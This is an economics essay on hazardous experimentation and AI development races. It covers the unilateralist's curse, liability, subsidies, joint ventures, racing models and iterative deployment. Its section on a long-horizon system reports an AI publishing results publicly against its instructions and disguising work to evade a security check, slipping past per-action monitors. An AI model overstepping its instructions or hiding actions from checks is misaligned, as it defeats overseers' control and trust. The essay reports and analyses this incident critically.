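A deadline also affects what people tell each other. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies two partners who can each hide a success. With plenty of time left, they work slowly and announce a success as soon as they have one. Close to the deadline, both work as hard as they can, and a partner who succeeds keeps quiet so that the other will keep trying. The best deadline is neither too near nor too far, but hidden successes can still lead the partners to produce more breakthroughs than are worth the effort. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*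 (Külpmann, 2025) finds a similar last-minute rush in teams that don't know how much work their project needs.

In these models, haste wastes effort and causes some delay. With a dangerous technology, it can also make warnings useless. Suppose each of twenty trials has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance of producing a lesser failure that would persuade everyone to stop. If people run the trials one after another, the total chance of a catastrophe is 4.7 per cent, because a warning usually comes first. If a deadline makes them run all twenty at once, the chance rises to 18.2 per cent. Secrecy does the same damage, because people can't respond to a failure they don't know about.

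If a deadline ends permission to run trials unless someone makes the case for renewing it, delay leads to fewer trials. A deadline is harmful when it rewards people for having released something in time.

### Steering users and punishing those who stop

An online service can get people to try new options by recommending them without saying which ones are untested. Halac and colleagues cite Kremer, Mansour and Perry, and also Che and Hörner, among those who have studied how partial disclosure can help a group learn. Suppose users follow recommendations if at least 60 per cent of them turn out well, and 40 per cent of untested options are good. If the service already has some options known to be good, up to two thirds of its recommendations can be untested before users stop following them.

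This does little harm if the worst outcome is a dull film. The user accepts a small risk in return for generally good advice, and later users benefit. With a damage spillover, the risk also falls on people who never used the service. The number of trials can also be very large. If each use of a dangerous product had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million recommended uses would carry a total risk of 63 per cent.

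Punishing people who stop experimenting is a stranger remedy. The threat is that if one player stops, everyone will. Hörner and colleagues' proofs cover only good news, but they conjecture that the threat would also work with breakdowns like those in Keller and Rady's model. Near the point where a planner would end the experiments, players would be willing to carry out the threat whether or not a breakdown had just occurred, because a breakdown would make them more worried and a short time without one would reassure them only slightly.

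When a failure harms everyone, a worried player may most want the others to stop. If they did stop whenever one player withdrew, the punishment would give every player a veto over all trials. But they might well continue. In Pitsuwan's case of permanent damage, people run trials because they keep the benefit and bear only a small part of the harm, and one player's withdrawal doesn't change that. To work, a punishment would have to take away something else, such as a firm's customers or funding, and it would then push the firm into trials it believes are too dangerous.

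### The most optimistic actor decides

Subsidies, prizes and exclusive rights can also attract new experimenters, which creates a risk that the earlier models leave out. In those models, everyone has the same belief about the danger, but real decision-makers disagree, and any one of them may be able to go ahead alone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people could each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges the action independently. If the action is harmful, each person has some chance q of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake and acts is then 1 − (1 − q)^N.

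If ten companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. With twenty companies, it is 88 per cent. A subsidy can do harm even if it attracts no new companies, because it makes existing ones less demanding about safety. If it raises each company's chance of a wrongful release from 10 to 15 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten releases a dangerous system rises from 65 to 80 per cent.

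The argument doesn't require anyone to be selfish or even biased. The average judgement may be quite accurate, but the person with the most favourable one decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

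Someone who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what the action is worth if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a case where an action is as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are about as large as the real differences in value. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but if four people could act, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that not every kind of agent is subject to the unilateralist's curse.

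That seems right for people who share a goal and know how many others face the same choice. It is less reassuring for companies competing for a prize, since a company that holds back out of modesty may lose. The original argument did not involve self-interest, which makes the problem worse here.

Sharing evidence helps if people disagree because they have seen different data. But it doesn't always produce agreement, and it can lead everyone to make the same mistake. If all ten companies relied on one flawed test, the chance of a dangerous release might fall from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, but none of them would be able to notice the flaw.

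Another option is to require approval from more than one actor. The table applies the same arithmetic to ten actors who judge independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous system and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe one.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | Almost zero |
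| 3 of 10 | 7% | Less than 0.001% |
| 6 of 10 (a majority) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 of 10 (everyone has a veto) | Almost zero | 65% |

Giving everyone a veto makes dangerous releases very unlikely but blocks most safe systems. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor now decides. In the table, requiring just two or three approvals removes most of the danger with almost no downside. That is a best case, because companies that use similar methods and want similar profits will tend to make the same mistakes, so their approvals will protect less than in the table.

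Who gets to vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those who could run the trial leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the trial was a bad idea. It also leaves out most of the people who might be harmed. If each country follows only its own rules, the same problem reappears between countries, because the most optimistic one will allow the trial.

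### Sharing results and running fewer trials

A research joint venture lets rivals share their results and often their costs. Whether this prevents duplicate trials depends on what the members could already see. The four manufacturers already saw each other's results, so the only effect of a joint venture would have been to keep them experimenting for 16.1 firm-years without a success instead of 6.9. If each firm-year carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, this would raise the total risk from 6.7 to 14.9 per cent.

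Renault and colleagues found, however, that two rival companies that hide their failures may run up to about twice as many trials of a bad technology as the planner would. If each trial carries a 1 per cent risk, a joint venture that stopped after ten failures, as the planner would, could cut the total risk from as much as 18.2 per cent to 9.6 per cent. So a joint venture improves safety most in an industry that keeps its failures secret.

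Joint ventures also reduce the number of independent decisions. If ten companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, formed two ventures with the same error rate, the chance that at least one would release a dangerous system would fall from 65 to 19 per cent. But the members would still have no reason to count harm to outsiders, so a venture alone corrects only part of the damage spillover.

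A single publicly funded experimenter goes further, since it can run each trial once and publish the result, and only one party can then make the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that lets the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. The rule removes the bias towards action but doesn't protect against poor judgement by the tallest person. Similarly, a public laboratory with a 10 per cent chance of error would still approve one in ten dangerous systems.

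This benefit disappears if private companies carry on as before. A public laboratory would then be an eleventh independent actor, raising the chance of a dangerous release from 65 to 69 per cent. A laboratory that replaced the companies would run more hazardous trials than they did if it were instructed to count everyone's gains from knowledge but ignore the damage.

### Paying for failures

Bounties for discovered failures address a problem in industrial research that Akcigit and Liu (2013) describe in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. Two firms pursue a risky project that may be a dead end, and each can secretly switch to a safer project with a smaller reward. A firm that finds the dead end keeps quiet, because its rival will then waste time on the risky project. After a long silence from its rival, a firm may also wrongly suspect a dead end and abandon a good project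 too early. In the model, firms hide their failures whenever the safer project has any value at all.

Akcigit and Liu propose a third party that collects payments from the firms in advance and rewards them for revealing dead ends. With the right payments, both firms join, disclose a dead end as soon as they find it, and then choose their projects as a planner would. If the trials are hazardous, running fewer duplicates also reduces the risk.

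Paying companies to report failures that have already hurt people can encourage riskier releases. Suppose a company gains 10 from a release that works and loses 30 from one that fails. It will go ahead if the chance of failure is below 25 per cent. If it receives a bounty of 10 for reporting the failure afterwards, it loses only 20 and will accept a chance of failure of up to 33 per cent. Paying the same bounty for a failure found in a contained test gives the company a reason to look for problems before release, without reducing its loss if the release fails.

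People still need to hear about failures in public use, but a government could get reports without paying the company responsible. It could reward an outsider who found the problem, or penalise the company for hiding it. Akcigit and Liu mention a similar penalty in human genome research. Under the Bermuda Principles, a 1996 agreement, scientists who refused to share their data would get no grant money.

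### What refusal costs

Rejecting remedies that increase the number of trials also does harm, because firms left to themselves abandon good processes more often than the planner would. If the process were a medical treatment, some patients would die because nobody had tried it for long enough.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical version of this objection to their own proposal, noting that dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither side has counted the cases, so the historical record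 doesn't settle much. It does suggest that discouraging independent action would be a mistake in a field where other pressures already hold people back.

Refusing to subsidize a trial loses knowledge only if the trial would not have happened anyway. In Pitsuwan's example with permanent damage, the generations already run every trial that the planner would want, so refusing the subsidy loses nothing. When the damage lasts one period, refusing it can forfeit a large gain. At d = 0.5, a generation that weighs only the direct effects of its own trial abstains, while the planner would still expect a net gain of 0.275 from letting trials begin.

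A subsidy is therefore still right if people can recover from the worst likely failure, if the trial's expected harm to others is small compared with what they learn from it, and if nobody would run the trial without the money. New antibiotics may be a good example. Halac and colleagues note that some people want prizes for them because the prospect of exclusive sales has not attracted enough research. A failed antibiotic can harm the patients who take it, but doctors can stop prescribing it. If a technology might permanently harm everyone, the same money could pay for contained tests, where the usual problem is still too few trials.

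The decision is hardest when waiting is also dangerous. If a technology might prevent a disaster as bad as the one it could cause, abstaining also puts everyone at risk, and the planner has to compare the two risks. Subsidizing a hazardous trial could then be justified, provided that the trial lowers the total risk and no safer test would provide the same information.

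## Do competing AI developers test and release too little or too much?

Paying for more trials makes sense only if developers run too few of them. In AI, a "trial" can be a public release or a contained test, and counting both as "experimentation" could hide the problems with each. A public release brings the developer revenue but exposes everyone else to the damage, so a developer left to itself may release too soon. It may also run too few contained tests, because they bring in no revenue and other people share the benefit of the findings.

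The worry about testing is older than the question of release timing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in making their systems safe. Researchers have since used economic models to study when companies release too soon and whether they might sometimes release too late.

### One developer on its own

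*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, starts with a model of a single developer over two periods. The developer's system is dangerous with probability d. A safe system earns 1 in each period it is on the market. A dangerous one causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the developer then pays L in liability and withdraws it.

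The developer can release now, or it can test in the first period and decide afterwards. The test never raises a false alarm, but it catches a dangerous system only with probability β. If both periods count equally, the two choices are worth

release now: 2(1 − d) − dL

test first: (1 − d) − d(1 − β)L

With L = 1 and β = 0.8, the developer does best to release at once if d is below 0.56, to test first if d is between 0.56 and 0.83, and to give up if d is above 0.83.

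A planner would also count the benefit to users and the harm that the developer doesn't bear. Suppose users gain twice what the developer earns, so a safe system is worth 3 per period to users and the developer combined, and a catastrophe does damage of 30. The planner would release the system at once only if d were below 0.11, and would abandon it if d were above 0.33. At d = 0.2, the planner would test the system first, but the developer releases it without testing. So a developer can release too much and test too little even without a competitor.

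Choi and colleagues show that the developer and the planner agree if the developer's liability is the same share of total harm as its profit is of total benefit. In this example, the right liability is 10, a third of the total harm, because the developer collects a third of the total benefit. Making it pay the full 30 would make it too cautious.

### The value of a head start

Competition changes when developers release their systems because an early release can win customers permanently. In the model, two developers that release in the same period split the market and the liability equally. If one releases a period earlier and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases.

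Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this advantage in AI. Users generate data that improve the system, a developer's best models help it build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may be weaker in some settings.

In the first case, the test is perfect, so the developers learn nothing from a release that they couldn't learn by waiting. With L = 1 and d = 0.55, a first-period release loses 0.1 on average, and two developers maximising their joint profit would both wait. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case, assuming an early release secures 80 per cent of the market.

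| What a developer does | Its expected profit if the systems share the same risk | Its expected profit if the risks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and so does its rival | 0.225 | 0.349 |
| Releases early while its rival waits | 0.260 | 0.310 |
| Releases early, and so does its rival | 0.175 | 0.299 |
| Waits while its rival releases early | 0.090 | 0.288 |

If the systems share the same risk, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. So both release early, and each earns 0.175 instead of the 0.225 it would have earned had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

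If the risks are unrelated, neither developer wants to go first, but each would follow a rival that did, since 0.299 is slightly more than 0.288. A developer loses less by following than by going first because the two then share the first-period loss. There are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both release. Fear of missing out can lead both to release, which is the worse outcome.

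Similar risks encourage developers to race because a head start helps only against a rival that is still in the market. If the risks are unrelated, a developer with a safe system has a 55 per cent chance of facing a rival whose system is dangerous, and that developer would then have the market to itself even if it arrived late. If both systems share the same risk, the rival's system must also be safe, so the developer is certain to face competition. Choi and colleagues think the shared-risk case describes AI well, because most leading language systems now derive from a small set of underlying models.

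Better tests don't necessarily solve the problem. With identical risks and the numbers above, both developers release immediately for any reasonably informative test. That is also best for the pair if the test catches fewer than about 90 per cent of dangerous systems, because they learn more from a real release than from the test. If the test improves beyond that point, they should wait, but they still release immediately.

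### Waiting for the rival to go first

The same model can produce the opposite problem, for example if d rises to 0.62, the test catches only 75 per cent of dangerous systems, and an early release secures only 60 per cent of the market. The systems still share the same risk, so one release would show both developers whether their systems are dangerous.

A developer that releases alone now expects to lose 0.012, while its rival, which watches and enters only if the system is safe, expects to gain 0.152. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects to gain 0.054. So neither goes first, even though an early release would raise their combined profit from 0.109 to 0.140. This is the same free-riding as among the four manufacturers. If the head start were raised to 80 per cent, one developer would release and the other would watch.

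With an 80 per cent head start, L = 1 and equal weight on both periods, a race can occur when d is between 0.50 and about 0.62, depending on the quality of the tests and the similarity of the systems. Between 0.62 and 0.73, developers may release too little for their own good. Above 0.73, they wait, as they would if they could coordinate. These ranges assume that developers settle on the better equilibrium when there are two, so fear of missing out makes races more common than the ranges imply. The thresholds are high because liability is low. If a catastrophe cost the developer nine times its profit per period, the first threshold would be 0.10 instead of 0.50.

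"Too little" here means too little for the developers' joint profit. In the free-riding example, a planner would want both developers to wait if the damage from a catastrophe were more than about 1.1 times the benefit of a safe system in one period. Everyone else would then want the industry's shortage of trials to continue, and a subsidy to end it would do harm.

Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a dangerous system stops the damage. They note that if withdrawal is impossible, the information from an early release is useless to the developer, who can no longer act on it. In their model, one developer's catastrophe does not hurt the other, who may even gain a monopoly.

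### Racing when everyone would suffer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. All the firms would suffer from a catastrophe. Each divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does.

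With more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms still race even though each can expect to lose from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 10, and otherwise the winner gains 10. A firm that achieves AGI expects 4 − 6 = −2. A firm that stands aside while its rival achieves it expects −6, and a firm that races with an even chance of winning expects 2 − 6 = −4. Racing is therefore better than standing aside, though both firms would prefer that neither built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms race "because other firms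 are racing".

This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result that holding back is the only equilibrium when the hazard is high enough. In the invented example, each firm would hold back if it could be sure the other would. A credible promise is therefore valuable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that commits to slower and safer development can lead its rivals to slow down too.

They find that the effects of other policies depend on the state of the market. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then invest in safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Mergers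 can help by reducing the number of competing firms.

A cautious public project can also help, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful instead of carrying on as before.

Economists don't agree that more competitors always mean more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has players choose how far to loosen the restraints on their technology. A looser system is more powerful and so more likely to win, but the least restrained system determines everyone's risk. If the common level of looseness is x, it can be an equilibrium only if

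((N − 1)/N²) × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

Here π is the value of winning to the keenest of the N players, divided by the harm from a catastrophe. The number α measures how strongly power determines the winner, and ε(x) is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1 per cent. The other players' preferences don't affect the result, because anyone more careful than the keenest player would be less likely to win without making the world safer.

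Suppose the unknown danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with α = 1 and π = 0.5. In the most cautious equilibrium, two players accept a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, while ten accept only 4 per cent. Complete recklessness is also an equilibrium for any number of players.

In Polborn's model, a large number of developers makes the race safer because a small increase in power rarely changes who wins in a crowded field. In the later paper, which Polborn co-wrote, an industry divided among more developers spends more of a fixed pool of resources on speed. Merging ten developers into five could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how developers get ahead. In both models, though, a single developer is safer than two.

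### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a simple race of this kind with participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

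The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The scoring rules strongly rewarded taking a little risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length that the rules imply, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units, even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, but only about 7 when it was 90 per cent.

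From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. They also could not predict a participant's choices from how much risk that person accepted in a separate gambling task.

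The clearest other pattern they found was that participants responded to each other. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This is a correlation, since the two players' earlier choices had already influenced each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each participant's first choice, and not significant when it leaves that choice out (p = 0.113). After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, a larger lead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. Researchers would have to predict the effect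 in advance and find it in a new experiment before anyone could rely on it.

A game like this can show that incentives alone are enough to make ordinary people choose a dangerous option often, but not how often AI developers do so. The participants played for a bonus of a few pounds, with no regulators or reputations to consider, and a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rivalry than about how people treat a danger to everyone.

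### Reading developers' behaviour

Developers' real decisions are harder to interpret. When a company delays or withholds a model, it may have found a danger, but it may also be waiting to learn from a rival's release or trying to improve a weak product. A pause after an incident during testing is better evidence of restraint, though it doesn't show whether the company had tested enough beforehand.

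Frequent changes of leader could also encourage either waiting or racing. If a developer loses its lead within months, a head start is worth little, and the Toulouse model predicts less racing and more waiting. But if the main prize goes to whoever first builds AGI, losing a temporary lead doesn't reduce that prize. Frequent changes also mean that some capable developer is always behind and has a reason to hurry.

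Choi and colleagues cite direct testimony from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one person's account, and he doesn't identify any test the company skipped or release it rushed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closure of safety teams at AI laboratories as a sign that competitors minimise the time and computing power they spend on safety. It argues that fear of coming second leads them to undervalue waiting. The closures fit that explanation, but a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. Better evidence would be a record of how much each developer spent on tests, what the tests found, and whether the developer postponed a release as a result.

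Some AI executives have called for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about, so public warnings are not a reliable sign of restraint either. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that even a purely self-interested firm can have reason to want regulation, because rules that bind everyone relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. If that is right, calls for regulation are evidence that firms feel this pressure, but they don't show how far the pace exceeds what would be best for everyone.

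### Could the pace be right, or even too slow?

Competition does not always push the pace above the social optimum. A developer ignores much of the harm it might do, but it also ignores much of the good, since users usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. In the single-developer example with L = 1 and β = 0.8, suppose users gain nine times what the developer earns and a catastrophe does damage of only 3. The planner would then release at once at any d below 0.81, but the developer only below 0.56. A rival that made the developer hurry could bring the release closer to the right date.

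Choi and colleagues may understate the benefits of competition, because their main model leaves out price cuts and differences between products. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an essay on when to build AI far beyond human ability, accepts that a pause can be worthwhile but warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm than good. A rule that delayed every release would also delay the ones that help people.

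This argument weakens as the worst possible outcome gets worse. The developer is too cautious only if the ratio of total benefit to its profit exceeds the ratio of total harm to its liability. If a shared catastrophe did a thousand times as much harm as the developer could pay for, total benefit would have to be more than a thousand times its profit for the developer to be too cautious.

The answer also depends on d, the probability of danger. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe did damage of 30, the planner and the developer would both release at once if d were below 11 per cent. Two people can therefore accept the same model and still disagree about whether developers are moving too fast, because one puts d at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. None of the models provides an estimate of d for a real system.

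Even someone who thinks that releases come too slowly may want more contained tests than developers will pay for, because others also learn from the results. This reason doesn't apply if the dangers that matter show up only in public use.

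## Must AI systems be released before we can learn how safe they are?

Some dangers may come to light only when many people use a system in ways its developer never thought of, so delaying its release also delays the evidence about those dangers. OpenAI gives this reason for releasing its systems step by step, and economic theory offers some support for it. But the argument holds only if people have no safer way to get the same evidence and can still act on it when it arrives.

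### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who decides how widely people will use AI in each of two periods. Full use yields a benefit b per period. If the technology is dangerous, full use also does damage h per period, and h is larger than b, so nobody would want to keep using a technology they knew was dangerous. Partial use reduces the benefit and the damage proportionally. If the technology is dangerous, the planner's chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of use, rising from 10 per cent at 10 per cent use to certainty at full use.

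Suppose b = 1, h = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would allow use only if d were below b/h = 0.25. Now suppose that the planner can learn, and that people can stop using the technology as soon as they discover the danger. Full use is then worth b − dh in the first period, plus a (1 − d) chance of another b in the second. It is worthwhile if d is below

(1 + δ)b / (h + δb)

which is 0.388 here. At d = 0.3, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the 70 per cent chance of a safe benefit in the second is worth 0.63 today. (Gans's manuscript has a sign error in this formula and a slip in a later one, so the figures here come directly from his payoffs. His qualitative conclusions still hold.)

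So a planner who thinks the technology is probably not worth using may still want everyone to use it at once. A small release would risk less, but in this model the planner would learn too little from it to expand it later.

The answer changes if nobody can undo the first period's use, because discovering the danger then only stops use from spreading further. With the same numbers, the planner allows full use only if d is below 0.149 and no use if d is above about 0.286. In between, partial use is best because it provides some evidence while limiting irreversible damage.

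Gans argues that laboratory tests can't always replace real-world use, because they can show a system's direct effects but not what happens once many people have adapted to it. Generative AI, for example, may discourage students at first by making it harder to assess them, but later give them new ways to learn. A regulator that relied on a short trial might block a tool that would have helped. Conversely, a social media algorithm could look harmless in a trial but change behaviour for the worse once it is widely used.

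Gans is concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he treats catastrophe mainly as a worry about future AGI. This affects how far his result extends. If the damage continued whatever anyone did after the first period, the planner could not use the news to prevent any of it, and the cut-off would fall from 0.388 back to 0.25, the same as if people had learned nothing. If the damage were also 100 instead of 4, the cut-off would be 0.01.

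Reversibility also depends on how a developer releases a system. A company can switch off a system that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the system's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, it cannot get them back. Even a system that can be switched off may be hard to give up once schools and businesses have reorganised around it. Gans therefore suggests funding several approaches to AI, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the industry for decades.

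### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company had published by March 2025, bases its argument on how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, from systems that could solve only toy problems to one that could change the world. If so, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were far more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

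OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this sense, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI practices what it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. This also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. The company concludes that in a continuous world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

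OpenAI doesn't claim that this will always work. It calls lessons from earlier systems "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially if training methods change. It also expects that some future systems may be too risky for ordinary release. In that case, it might test those systems in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools the systems helped create.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. He says that OpenAI released the system in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that nobody was being cautious because they expected a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). If he is right, GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, and holding back was part of the method. Brundage worries that the new account makes caution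 look like a mistake and leaves anyone with concerns to prove that danger is imminent.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an online essay, agrees that lessons from current systems are relevant to more powerful ones. For the same reason, it doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working today will work on future systems.

### A failure that the evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one of the company's general-purpose systems, which could work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The company allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the system began to misbehave in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured.

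Earlier systems usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, it published its results on a public website although it had been instructed to post them only inside the company. Another time, it disguised part of its work to get past a security check. Many existing safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

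OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the system to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

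This is good evidence that a developer's evaluations can miss failures that show up in use. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because it comes from OpenAI itself, the replay was small, and the company notes that a replayed system won't necessarily try the same thing again. The system had also openly described what it was doing, to its user and in its written reasoning, which must have made the failures easier to find.

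OpenAI learned all this without a public release, so the episode doesn't show that one was needed. But it does show that internal use can have effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the system had published, but other people had already seen them and went on to use them in their own work. Nobody suffered, because the results were harmless improvements to a public programming challenge, but if they had been dangerous, OpenAI would have withdrawn them too late.

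### Why fast progress can be a reason to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the economic case for going slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

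As in Keller and Rady's model of breakdowns, d falls as long as nothing goes wrong. But here d falls at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption partly as a simplification and partly by arguing that people can recognise many potential misuses before a technology is used everywhere. Waiting therefore lowers output without slowing learning. The planner lets sectors switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage, and adoption speeds up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

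In their numerical example, d, the chance that a disaster is coming, starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector that uses the technology then has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to stop using it. The chance that this happens to a given sector in the first year is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half of one per cent.

In an example sector, the damage would be three times the sector's output from the new technology. The two technologies start out equally good, but the old one improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. The planner discounts the future at 4 per cent. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the loss from getting stuck with the new technology at the start would be about 193 times the sector's annual output, including the lost old output and all later damage. A half per cent risk of that is an expected loss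 of nearly a year's output, so the sector should wait. After about 35 years, the new technology is 23 per cent better than the old one, d has fallen to about 4 per cent, and the sector should switch.

If the new technology instead improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the damage it could do grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The cost of getting stuck at the start rises to about 1,050 times annual output, and the same sector should wait about 48 years. For the whole economy, the time to full adoption rises from about 40 years to almost 60.

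The potential benefits also grow faster, which puts most of them far in the future. A few years' delay therefore loses only a small share of them, while starting too early could lose nearly everything. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the planner's best level of adoption falls towards zero.

With faster growth, sectors where the damage would be no larger than their output should switch after about 9 years instead of 18, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. The case for delay in other sectors depends on the damage growing with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation or something else could prevent misuse.

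### Where the two models differ

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that private companies may do harm and that a planner should respond to new evidence. They differ mainly over how that evidence arrives and whether people can undo adoption. Gans shows this by adding a contained test to his own model. The test has a fixed chance of finding the danger, however few people use the technology. The table gives the planner's best level of use in the first period when the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous technologies and, as before, b = 1, h = 4 and δ = 0.9.

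| How people learn about the danger | Can they undo first-period use? | Best use if d = 0.20 | Best use if d = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Yes or no | 100% | None |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| Through a contained test | Yes | 100% | None |
| Through a contained test | No | None | None |

When d is 0.27, the planner would release the technology only to learn from it, so an available contained test removes the reason for release. When d is 0.20, the planner would allow full use even without learning anything, but waits for the test result if use is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give this advice, and it follows in Gans's model once he adopts their assumptions.

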